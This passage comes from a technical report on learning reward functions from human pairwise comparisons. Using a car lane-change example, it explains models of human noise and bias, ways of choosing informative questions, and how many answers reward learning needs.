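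People may also decline to choose because the options are too different to compare. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish equivalent options from incomparable ones, such as a faster drive and a safer one. Suppose our passenger presses "about equal" because they can't weigh a smooth ride against a large gap. The program treats this as an exact exchange rate of one unit of smoothness for one unit of clearance, when the passenger meant that they had no exchange rate.

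Drago and colleagues therefore allow four answers and give each trajectory a separate score for every objective. "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the two trajectories' scores vary more across objectives. This spread is large if A is ahead on one objective and behind on the other, and zero if the trajectories are identical. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss. The loss measures how badly the model fits the answers, and a program that minimizes a non-convex loss can settle on a fit that is not the best. The designer also ends up with several rewards instead of one, and someone still has to decide how to trade them off before the car can change lanes.

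### What a wrong beta does

Many researchers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or pick a value by rule of thumb. The choice determines how much a mistaken answer changes the program's belief. Here is the belief in the three candidates after the mistaken answer A, and then after the contradictory answer B, for three assumed values of β.

| Assumed β | Belief after A | Belief after A, then B |
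|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.0006 | 0.003, 0.99, 0.003 |

When β is too low, the program learns slowly. When it is too high, one mistaken answer nearly eliminates a candidate, and two conflicting answers make the program almost certain that the passenger is indifferent.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that this lopsidedness is general. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the program assumes. If they do make one, the probability the program gives their answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For our passenger's mistaken A, that probability is 0.38 when β is 5 and 0.12 when β is 20. Ghosal and colleagues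 recommend guessing a low β when in doubt, and their simulations of a robot moving around a grid support this.

Their study with seven people is less conclusive about comparisons. When people demonstrated a route with deliberately slippery controls, fitting β to each person's answers worked better than assuming β = 1. For comparisons it made little difference, because the participants rarely chose the worse route. The evidence that β matters for comparisons therefore comes mainly from simulation. The participants were judging routes on a grid and had been told the reward. Real lane changes are probably harder to judge, so mistakes should be more common.

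### Estimating beta from repeated questions

A program can measure how erratic someone's answers are by asking each question several times. If a person picks B over A a fraction p of the time, then under the model ln(p / (1 − p)) equals β times the difference in reward between B and A. Repeating one question gives only this product, but repeating two different questions can be enough to find β and the reward differences separately, as long as the weight vector's length is fixed at 1.

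Suppose that, over a very large number of repeats, the passenger picks B over A 62.2% of the time and the five-second lane change over a six-second one 67.8% of the time. The logarithms are 0.50 and 0.74. Compared with the six-second lane change, the five-second one has 0.086 less smoothness and 0.25 more clearance. Writing s and c for β times the weights on smoothness and clearance, we get

0.5c − 0.5s = 0.50,

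0.25c − 0.086s = 0.74.

The solution is close to s = 3 and c = 4. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so β is about 5 and the weights are about 0.6 and 0.8.

Estimating β this way takes many answers. With ten repeats, the passenger could easily pick B as few as five times or as many as eight, and even a hundred repeats leave an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them out of habit, which makes them look more reliable than they are. The estimate of β is then too high, which does more harm than one that is too low. Spacing out the repeats and swapping the two motions' positions on the screen should help.

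Ghosal and colleagues use calibration instead. They tell people what reward to apply, collect their answers, and find the β that makes those answers most probable. Since the reward is known, β is the only unknown. In their simulations, five answers for each of four known rewards were enough. But a person applying someone else's scoring rule may be more or less careful than when judging their own comfort. A program can also learn β and the weights together by sampling both. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the mathematics for this but warns that choosing questions takes much more computation.

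### People who judge skill instead of outcome

The response model assumes that people compare the total reward of what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so it has the lower total, but most people would say it shows the better driving.

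Their alternative is regret, which here means how far a clip falls short of the best that the driver could have done from the same starting point. If V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a state, then, for a system without chance,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The first car starts safe, so V(start) is 0. It earns 0 and ends with V at −100, so its regret is 100. The second car starts with V at −1, because a scrape is its best possible outcome. It loses 1 and ends safe, so its regret is 0. The response model keeps its logistic form, but the person now tends to pick the clip with less regret.

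Knox and colleagues compared the models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid and had learned what each event was worth in dollars. The prediction loss was 0.69 for pure guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which means they typically gave the answer people chose a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better but left most of their variation unexplained. The rewards learned with regret also tended to produce better driving. Total reward did even worse before the researchers collected extra pairs chosen to help it. They designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was not, which should have put regret at a disadvantage, since it assumes people can recognise the best choice.

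The difference is smaller for the lane change. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two models agree when there is no randomness and both motions start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Our queries meet these conditions as long as the passenger sees the whole manoeuvre. If the program showed only the first 2.5 seconds, the gap to the truck would be 17.5 metres in both clips and A would be smoother, so total reward would favour A for anyone who cares about smoothness at all. A passenger who can tell that A will finish close to the truck might still pick B, and no weights in the total-reward model could explain that answer.

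Comparing clips also causes a problem when tasks vary in length. A constant added to the reward at every step cancels out when two clips are equally long, as it does for whole trajectories, so the answers can't determine that constant. But the constant can change which behaviour is best. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, adding 2 points per step means it gains 1 point instead, and it does best by never reaching the goal. Answers based on regret would distinguish the two rewards, because regret is measured against the best behaviour.

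### People who look at only one thing

The standard model applies the same β to every feature of a trajectory. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β in each question, and a β of 0 means that the person ignored the feature. Suppose our passenger was looking at a phone and felt the ride but didn't notice the gap. If the program sets β to 5 for smoothness and 0 for clearance, the probability of answer A becomes 0.92, 0.85 and 0.66 for the three candidates, since anyone who attends only to the ride will probably pick A. The belief becomes 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. The standard model would have cut the 75-degree candidate to 0.10 because it assumes that the passenger also compared the gaps.

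A program can't easily infer what someone paid attention to, so Merker and colleagues tell people which feature to consider before they answer. In a simulated coffee-carrying task, twelve participants answered ten questions for each of two features in each of four conditions. The explanation and the edited starting belief each led to rewards closer to the one participants had been asked to teach, and combining them worked best. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation. The researchers told the program which feature it was missing, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the program has to infer that from demonstrations.

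Directing attention to one feature also has a drawback. If the passenger always judges only the gap, their answers never show how much smoothness they would give up for it. For this reason, the learned reward in some of Merker and colleagues' simulations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

### Errors that more answers don't remove

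Random mistakes average out, as they did over the passenger's ten answers, but systematic ones do not. If the passenger judges the lane changes on a screen that makes every gap look a fifth smaller, they answer as if the weight on clearance were 0.64 instead of 0.8. More answers then concentrate the program's belief around the wrong weights, and the planner chooses a lane change of 3.7 seconds with an 11.3-metre gap instead of one of 3.5 seconds with a 12.6-metre gap.

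Fitting β can partly compensate for some systematic human errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalue the future, people who judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment, and people who are too optimistic about chance events. With demonstrations from these simulated people, fitting β reduced the reward lost in the first two cases but not in the third. Even in those two cases, a program that knew the exact bias often did much better.

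*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of error did far more damage than the errors themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A program that assumes ordinary random mistakes infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good, which it would not do if it modeled the person as short-sighted.

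Much of this evidence comes from demonstrations, where the program has to guess what other options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong guess about those options can, in the worst case, make the program learn the opposite of the true reward. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the program chooses both options and shows them to the person.

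Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny, deliberately constructed errors in the model of the person can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The passenger's misleading screen is a mild case, with a loss of about a tenth of the gap. The worst-case result matters more to a designer who can't check those assumptions.

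The program's model of the machine can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies systems whose state the program can only estimate. People judge what the machine did, while the program computes features from its own estimate of the state. The paper shows that this mismatch adds a term to the error in the reward, on top of the error from having few answers. If the car actually gains on the truck at 5.5 metres per second and the program assumes 5, then A leaves a gap of 2.5 metres instead of the 5 the program computes. The passenger will avoid A more often than the program expects, and the program will overestimate how much they care about clearance. More answers won't correct this error, but a better speed estimate will.

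A designer can try to get people to answer as the response model assumes, rather than fit the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways. Showing people the total reward or regret of each clip made their answers follow the chosen model closely, but the designer must already know the reward to do this. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked, but it may have tired them, and in a follow-up they failed to apply one of the models to a new task. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant for some models and settings but not others. Wording is the most practical of the three for car passengers. Depending on the response model, the designer should ask either "Which ride would you rather have?", which is about the outcome, or "Which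 was better driving?", which is about skill.

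## Choosing which comparison to ask next

The program has to choose which two motions to show the passenger. For the lane change, it could offer any two durations between 2.5 and 6 seconds, and some pairs are far more informative than others. If the two rides are almost the same, the passenger's answer is close to random. If everyone would prefer the same ride, the program can predict the answer and learns nothing from it.

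An ideal program would plan all its questions together, allowing for every possible sequence of answers. According to *Asking Easy Questions*, this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves it quickly when there are many possible questions. Programs therefore choose greedily. They score each possible question as if it were the last, ask the one with the highest score, update the belief and repeat. The next section covers how much worse a greedy program can do than an ideal one.

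### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues introduced the rule that most later work starts from, which is to look for the question that removes the most belief. After an answer, the program's updated belief adds up to less than 1 until the program rescales it, and the missing part is what the answer removed. When the passenger picked A in the previous section, the products added up to 0.5, so the answer removed half of the belief. Sadigh and colleagues call the total belief the volume. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives a longer account of the rule.

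The program can't know which answer it will get, so it prepares for the less helpful one:

score = min( E[1 − P(A)], E[1 − P(B)] ),

where E is the average over the belief. With only two answers, 1 − P(A) is the same as P(B), so the score is the smaller of the two probabilities that the program gives to the answers. It can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the program has no idea what the person will say. With a belief of one third in each of the 15-, 45- and 75-degree candidates, the average probability of picking A over B is 0.5, so this question gets the top score.

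For a car, a question consists of a starting state, the movements of any other cars, and two sequences of controls. There are too many combinations to list, so the program builds its question by adjusting the controls:

1. It draws a sample of weight vectors from the belief.
2. It takes a starting state and two control sequences, uses the dynamics f to predict both trajectories, and computes the difference between their features, ψ.
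3. It computes the score by averaging over the sampled weights. The score changes smoothly with ψ, and ψ changes smoothly with the controls, so the program can work out which small change to each control would raise the score.
4. It makes those changes and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising. Then it shows the person the two trajectories.

Any question built this way is one that the car can physically drive, because both trajectories come out of f.

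Sadigh tested the method on a simulated car sharing a road with one other vehicle. The reward had five features, covering road edges, lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A simulated person with hidden weights answered the questions, and after 200 of them the belief had settled close to those weights. The method got closer than two alternatives. One picked the best question from a ready-made sample instead of building its own. The other drew two weight vectors from the current belief, worked out the best trajectory for each in a random traffic situation, and asked the person to compare them, without considering how informative the question would be.

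In a further test, Sadigh dropped the requirement that questions correspond to real trajectories and allowed any feature differences. All the programs learned faster. Choosing questions actively still helped, but building them no longer beat picking from a sample. With only five features, a sample of made-up feature differences covers the possibilities well, but a sample of real trajectories does not. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding two motions that the car can make and whose features differ usefully.

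Sadigh also ran a small study in which each person answered 10 questions. Participants preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered versions of those weights. The weights were similar, as mentioned earlier, and the program began with a reference belief instead of a blank one, so this is better evidence that the starting belief was sensible than that 10 questions can capture one person's taste.

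### Why two identical motions get the top score

*Asking Easy Questions* identified a flaw in volume removal two years later. Suppose the program shows the passenger lane change A twice and asks which is better. Whatever their weights, the passenger picks each copy half the time. The smaller of the two answer probabilities is then 0.5, so this useless question gets the highest possible score. The paper proves that showing copies of a single trajectory achieves the maximum score for any number of options.

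The rule still worked in practice because the program searches by making small improvements until it can't find another, and it can stop at many points before it reaches a pair of identical trajectories. The researchers conclude that volume removal works because the search is imperfect, so a better search would make the questions worse.

Even when the two trajectories differ, the rule doesn't distinguish questions that are hard for the program from questions that are hard for the person. In the paper's example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody could tell those speeds apart.

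### Information gain

Their remedy is to score a question by its information gain, measured in bits. For an answer that the person gives with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The score is

information gain = H(average of P(A)) − average of H(P(A)),

with both averages taken over the belief. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights, and it comes entirely from the person's own wavering. A question scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

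The average probability of choosing A over B is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Someone with the 15-degree weights picks A 85% of the time, which gives an uncertainty of 0.60 bits. The 75-degree weights also give 0.60 bits, and the 45-degree weights give 1 bit because someone with them is indifferent. The average is 0.73 bits, so the question is expected to provide 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 bits of information. Apart from rounding, this matches the drop in uncertainty about the passenger's weights, from 1.58 bits to 1.32 whichever answer the passenger gives.

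| Question | P(first option) for 15°, 45°, 75° | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 bits |
| A against A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Features (1, 0) against (0, 1) | 0.97, 0.50, 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.54 bits |
| 6 seconds against 2.5 seconds | 0.97, 0.54, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.51 bits |

No lane change can produce either ride in the third question. If the car could produce both, the question would give twice as much information as A against B, because the two rides differ twice as much in each feature and anyone with a preference would express it reliably. To score 1 on smoothness and 0 on clearance, the car would have to finish a metre past the truck's bumper. To score 0 on smoothness and 1 on clearance, it would have to change lanes in 2.2 seconds with a sideways acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, but moving 3.5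 metres sideways in that time requires 2.9 metres per second squared. The most informative comparison the car can produce is its gentlest lane change against its briskest, which gives 0.51 bits. Volume removal ranks this comparison below showing the passenger the same ride twice.

The two rules move further apart after the first answer. Say the passenger picks B, as they usually would, and the belief in the three candidates becomes 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57. These are some of the possible second questions:

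| Lane changes compared | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 seconds | 0.45 | 0.08 bits |
| 2.5 and 4 seconds | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| 2.5 and 5 seconds | 0.39 | 0.33 bits |
| 2.5 and 6 seconds | 0.30 | 0.38 bits |

Volume removal favours comparing 2.5 seconds with 4, a question for which the program gives both answers equal chances. Information gain favours comparing 2.5 seconds with 6, even though the program already gives the passenger a 70% chance of picking the brisk ride. Someone with the 15-degree or 75-degree weights would answer that question almost without error, so a surprising answer would be very informative. Comparing 3 seconds with 4 is worth very little, although it looked like a sensible question at the start of this report.

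### How much easier the questions were

The researchers compared the rules in four simulations: an abstract linear system, a car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. To save time, they generated 500,000 questions from random controls and had each rule choose from that list. Over 100 simulated people per task, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain than on those chosen by volume removal. They made only slightly fewer than on random questions, so most of the difference in mistakes between the two rules came from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

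Fifteen people then took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about the real Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the two motions apart, but that difference was statistically significant only in the two simulated tasks. After those two tasks, they watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain.

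This is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal with real people. The study didn't include random questions, so it doesn't show how much actively choosing questions helps. The mini-golf experiment described earlier, in which chosen questions beat random ones, comes closer to showing that. The participants also ranked the features by importance first, which probably made their answers more consistent than a passenger's would be.

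The program can also subtract a cost from each question's score, which provides a way to decide when to stop asking, as a later section explains. The researchers tried a cost that favours questions in which one feature differs much more than the rest, since these are easier to interpret. Such questions aren't always available. In the lane change, duration changes smoothness and clearance together, so A and B differ by 0.5 in both, and no choice of durations isolates one feature.

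### When two motions are too different

In the standard response model, answers always become more reliable as the difference in reward grows. This is why maximizing information gain led to a lane-change question that compared two extremes, a ride that throws the passenger sideways and one that ends at the truck's bumper. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also struggle when two options have too little in common.

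Some preference models assume that a person has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In the usual version, the reliability of an answer depends on the difference between the two squared distances. Suppose a passenger's favourite lane change lasts 3 seconds. Comparing 3 with 4 seconds gives squared distances of 0 and 1, a difference of 1. Comparing 5 with 6 seconds gives 4 and 9, a difference of 5, so the model predicts a much more reliable answer between two rides the passenger dislikes. Nadagouda and colleagues divide the difference by √(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the squared distances. This gives 1 for 3 against 4 seconds and 0.51 for 5 against 6, which seems closer to how people feel about two bad options.

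The program can then calculate a good question directly instead of searching a list. It approximates its belief about the favourite point with a Gaussian, finds the direction in which the Gaussian is widest, and places the two options on opposite sides of the average in that direction. Each option's distance from the average is roughly the total spread of the belief, though in practice the program fine-tunes it. If the program estimates that the passenger's favourite lasts 4 seconds, give or take 0.5, it asks the passenger to compare 3.5 and 4.5 seconds. As the belief narrows, the two options move closer together.

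With simulated answers, this method did better than an earlier way of calculating questions when the noise was high, but not when it was low. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair because the earlier method was not designed for their response model. They also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, and their method gave the lowest tracking error in all four tests, well below the error from random questions. Searching a list of candidates for the most informative question did about as well in some tests but took more computation. The approach assumes that people answer unreliably when options are far apart, which the simulations can't test.

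### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

Information gain measures the reduction in uncertainty about the weights, whether or not that uncertainty affects what the car does. Under the 75-degree weights, the best lane change is the shortest one allowed, 2.5 seconds, and the same is true at any angle above about 74 degrees. Questions that only separate 75 from 85 degrees therefore use up the passenger's patience without changing the ride.

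One alternative is to choose questions by maximum regret, where regret is the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) for this rule. In a simple version, the program takes two candidate sets of weights from its belief, finds the best trajectory for each, and calculates how much reward would be lost under each set if the car followed the other's best trajectory. It scores each pair by multiplying the combined loss by the probability of both candidates, then shows the person the two trajectories from the highest-scoring pair.

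In our example, a car that plans for the 15-degree weights takes 5.9 seconds. That ride is worth 0.32 to someone with the 75-degree weights, whose best ride is worth 0.91, so they lose 0.59. Someone with the 15-degree weights loses 0.67 on the ride planned for the 75-degree weights. No other pair of candidates has losses close to these, so the first question compares 5.9 and 2.5 seconds, almost the same as the information-gain question. After the passenger picks B, the 15-degree candidate is unlikely, so the score for that pair drops to 0.070, just below the 0.071 for the 45- and 75-degree pair. The next question compares 3.8 and 2.5 seconds, the two rides the program might really have to choose between.

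Another option is to score each question by how much its answer should improve the ride. Before the program asks anything, the best plan for our three candidates is a lane change of 3.8 seconds, with an average reward of 0.834. If the program first asks about A and B and plans with the updated belief, the average rises to 0.862. Asking about 2.5 and 6 seconds instead raises it to 0.882. A program that knew the weights would reach 0.930.

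A designer can also apply the information-gain formula to groups of weights instead of individual weights. The program groups all weights that lead to the same behaviour, for instance the same ranking of trajectories, and scores a question by how much the answer would reveal about which group is correct. All angles above 74 degrees would then form one group, and the program would stop asking questions that only distinguish between them.

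The saving depends on where the car will drive. If the car gains on the truck at 2 metres per second instead of 5, the best lane change takes 3.3 seconds at 75 degrees but still 2.5 seconds at 85. A program that stopped asking because the two angles were equivalent in the original traffic would have to guess between them. Behaviour-based rules therefore suit a machine with one fixed job, but a reward that has to carry over to new situations needs either plain information gain or a group definition that covers those situations.

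### Changing the scene as well as the motions

Traffic also affects how much the program can learn from a comparison. Suppose it has narrowed the passenger's weights to 65 or 75 degrees, each equally likely. When the car is gaining at 5 metres per second, the most informative pair of lane changes yields only about 0.021 bits, and telling the two candidates apart would take dozens of answers. Two brisk lane changes can test an exchange rate on which the candidates disagree, but they feel almost the same. Two very different lane changes test a rate on which the candidates agree. If the car gains at 2 metres per second, lane changes of 2.5 and 6 seconds differ by only 7 metres of gap instead of 17.5. This exchange rate falls between those the two candidates would accept, and the question yields 0.033 bits, about 50% more.

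Sadigh and colleagues already let their program choose the starting state and the other car's movements. Tung and colleagues' method, CRED, searches for the scene separately. For a given scene, the program samples many weight vectors from the belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it plans the trajectory the robot would take if those were the true weights. It then computes the information gain for every pair of trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest gain. An outer loop searches over scenes by fitting a Gaussian process to the information gains found so far, then trying the scene with the highest sum of predicted gain and a bonus for uncertainty.

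CRED generates trajectories the same way as the weaker alternative in Sadigh's experiment, by sampling two weight vectors and finding the best motion for each. It also searches over many such pairs and over scenes. Every trajectory it shows is a sensible attempt at the task for a person with the sampled weights, which random controls rarely produce.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with 10 simulated people in each of three tasks. In the first, a lunar lander had to touch down in wind that CRED could vary. In the second, a robot arm carried coffee over a table on which CRED could rearrange the objects. In the third, a delivery robot crossed a street network where CRED could change the surfaces. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible feature values.

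| Task | Questions needed | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 4 to pass 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Coffee over a table | 10 to pass 0.95 | 0.979 |
| Delivery route | about 16 to level off, below 0.95 | 0.906 |

A competing method that explored around the best plan for the average weights, in the style of Christiano and colleagues, stalled at around 0.6. It ran out of informative pairs after about eight questions because it could only show features present in its one scene. Removing either the scene search or the sampled weights made CRED slower or less accurate. Choosing scenes at random was usually worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random motions in random scenes performed about as well as CRED. Those motions didn't have to reach the destination, so their features varied more.

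People found such motions harder to judge. In a study, 25 participants each answered six questions per task for each method. On the table task, CRED produced a median correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for random motions in random scenes and 0.51 for the average-weights method. For delivery routes, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random motions on the table task. Participants also rated CRED's questions as easier and less mentally demanding.

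The researchers told participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This let them measure accuracy, but six questions may be less effective when people judge by their own taste. CRED also needs a lot of computation because it must plan several trajectories for every scene it considers.

### Several questions at once

When choosing a question takes a long time, the person has to wait after every answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* reduces the waiting by choosing a group of questions together. The program samples the belief and runs its search once per group, and the person answers the whole group before the next update. Because the program can't use the first answer when it picks the second question, it generally needs more answers to reach the same accuracy.

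Taking the highest-scoring questions makes this loss worse, because they tend to be nearly identical. In our example, the best first question compares 2.5 with 6 seconds and yields 0.51 bits, and the next best are pairs such as 2.6 and 6. Asking the best question twice yields 0.77 bits in total, so the second copy adds only 0.26. A batch method therefore looks for high-scoring questions that differ from each other. Later work by the same group uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives higher probability to sets whose items are less alike.

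The lane change has only one unknown angle, so there is little variety among questions, and a repeated question is still fairly good. With five or six features, each question in a batch can cover a different trade-off, and the batch loses much less. Batches work with volume removal, information gain or any other greedy rule, because they need only a belief and a score for each question. They make most sense when the program is slow and the person is quick, or when several people can answer at the same time. If a passenger takes most of a minute to watch and judge two rides, the program may be able to plan ahead while they watch.

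### When the person has to feel each motion

All of the methods so far assume that the program can predict a trajectory's features before it shows the trajectory to anyone. That assumption fails when the features are effects on the person. For example, the wearer of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk, may care about tiredness and stability. The controller's settings affect these differently for each wearer, and the effects change as the wearer gets used to the device, so the only way to learn a setting's effects is to try it on the wearer.

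*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) describes a program that learns a forward model, which predicts outcomes from device settings, together with a Gaussian process that represents how the wearer values those outcomes. In each round, the wearer tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one, so every trial gives both a measurement of the outcomes and a preference.

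Ordinary information gain works badly with this arrangement because the program may pick a setting that it expects to give an informative comparison, and then get a quite different outcome if the forward model is wrong. Park and Collins instead have the program look one step ahead, a method they call boundary lookahead. The program gathers a set of settings that the wearer might like about as much as the current one, and whose outcomes it could predict better with more trials. For each candidate trial, it estimates how much the trial would reduce its uncertainty about both outcomes and preferences across the whole set. The method is related to scoring questions by how much they improve the result, which Park and Collins trace to a 2023 paper by Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh.

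The method was tested on 30 simulated wearers, each with eight outcomes, randomly generated responses and preferences, noisy measurements, and gradual adaptation to the device. The goal was to predict each wearer's true preference with at most 10% error on pairs ranging from nearly equal to clearly different. Random trials needed 958 questions, information gain needed 563, and boundary lookahead needed 413. At two minutes per trial, boundary lookahead saves about 18 hours compared with random trials.

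Answering 413 questions would still take almost 14 hours of walking, and most of that time goes to pairs with nearly equal rewards. The simulated wearer picks the wrong option 24% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.2% of the time when they differ by 0.08. On a test set without the closest pairs, boundary lookahead reached 10% errors after about 50 questions, or an hour and 40 minutes. A designer who only wants a comfortable setting may not need the finer distinctions.

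Information gain needed fewer questions than random trials when there were few outcomes, but more when there were many. Park and Collins suggest that this is because it selects questions with high disagreement in regions where the program has hardly any data and is only extrapolating. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage as outcomes were added. Leaving out an outcome the wearer cared about did much more harm than including one the wearer didn't care about, so Park and Collins recommend keeping any outcome that could plausibly matter.

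Better preference predictions didn't always lead to a better final setting. When the program could choose freely among all settings after 1,000 questions, boundary lookahead and information gain did about equally well. Boundary lookahead did better when the researchers restricted half of the settings to narrow ranges, as a new device or a safety limit might, and had the program choose again. The simulated wearers had smooth preferences that a Gaussian process can represent well, although the method still worked when the researchers generated wearers in three other ways. Nobody has tested the method on people, who may tire long before comparing 50 ways of walking.

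## How many answers are needed in theory

Query complexity is the number of answers a program needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Simple arithmetic gives a rough minimum. With real people, the number needed is well above that minimum, mostly because the last questions are the hardest to answer.

### Counting in bits

With the length of the weight vector fixed, a program that learns d weights has d − 1 unknowns. Suppose the designer wants a direction within ε radians of the true one. Divide the possible directions into patches about ε across. Each unknown multiplies the number of patches by about 1/ε, so there are about (1/ε)^(d−1) of them. One answer gives at most one bit, which at best halves the number of patches still possible. The program therefore needs at least about

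(d − 1) log₂(1/ε) answers.

With four weights and ε = 0.1 (a little under 6 degrees), that comes to roughly 10 answers. Measuring the patches exactly gives 12 if each weight could be positive or negative, and 8 if the designer already knows that all four are positive.

An answer carries less than one bit of information when people sometimes make mistakes. If a person answers correctly with probability p, each answer carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the uncertainty formula used for information gain.

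| Chance of a correct answer | Bits per answer | Answers for four weights, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 85% | 0.39 | 26 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |

The same formula covers quadratic costs. A cart that balances a pole has four state variables and one control, so its cost has 10 free parameters and requires about 33 error-free answers. A drone with four rotors has 12 state variables and four controls, so its cost has 87 free parameters and requires about 290 error-free answers, or about 740 if the person is right 85% of the time. At the 44 seconds per answer that Shankar and colleagues measured, 740 answers would take about nine hours.

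Shi and Knox give an algorithm that achieves nearly the same growth, with the number of questions proportional to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features and R is the size of the starting region. Each question splits the region of weights still possible through its centre, so either answer removes a good part of it. This result relies on error-free answers and made-up feature values.

A real car can't produce every combination of feature values. In the lane-change example, each pair of rides tests one exchange rate, and so one angle. Pairs of real rides test only angles from 14 degrees (two rides of about 6 seconds) to 74 degrees (two rides of about 2.5 seconds). A program that shows only real rides therefore can't tell 80 degrees from 85, however many answers it gets. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* also uses queries about imagined feature values,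 and notes that many of the imagined trajectories may be physically implausible, though preferences over them can still be useful.

### Choosing questions against drawing them at random

For the lane change, bisection is the most efficient plan if the answers are error-free. The program starts with the range from 0 to 90 degrees and asks a question that tests 45, such as A against B. Our passenger, at 53 degrees, picks B, so the range shrinks to 45 to 90. The next two questions test 67.5 and 56.25 degrees. After seven answers, the program has narrowed the angle to between 52.7 and 53.4 degrees, a range less than 1 degree wide.

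If each question instead tests an angle drawn at random, the tested angles lie about 90/m degrees apart on average after m questions. The nearest one on each side of the passenger's angle is therefore typically 90/m degrees away. The remaining range is about 180/m degrees wide, so narrowing it to 1 degree takes about 180 questions, most of which earlier answers already settle. Doubling the accuracy takes one more answer with bisection, but twice as many answers with random questions.

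### What near-ties do to the count

Bisection works this well only if the passenger can answer every question, and the questions get harder as the range narrows. The seventh question tests 52.7 degrees, and a suitable pair is a ride of 2.5 seconds and one of 5.1. A passenger at 53.1 degrees values these two rides almost equally. With β at 5, the passenger picks the better one 50.9% of the time, and the answer carries about 0.00025 bits, so one bit would take some 4,000 such answers. The table above does not show this because it uses the same error rate for every question.

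A better plan is to repeat a question that people near the current estimate answer differently, and count how often each option wins. Offered 2.5 seconds or 6, our passenger picks the gentle ride 33% of the time, and that share changes by 2.4 percentage points for each degree of angle. After n answers, the observed share is typically off by 47/√n points. Estimating the angle to within 1 degree therefore takes about 370 answers, and half a degree takes about 1,500. The number of answers needed grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

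| Accuracy | No mistakes, bisection | No mistakes, random | β = 5, best question | β = 5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5 | 36 | 15 | 100 |
| 2° | 6 | 90 | 93 | 630 |
| 1° | 7 | 180 | 370 | 2,500 |

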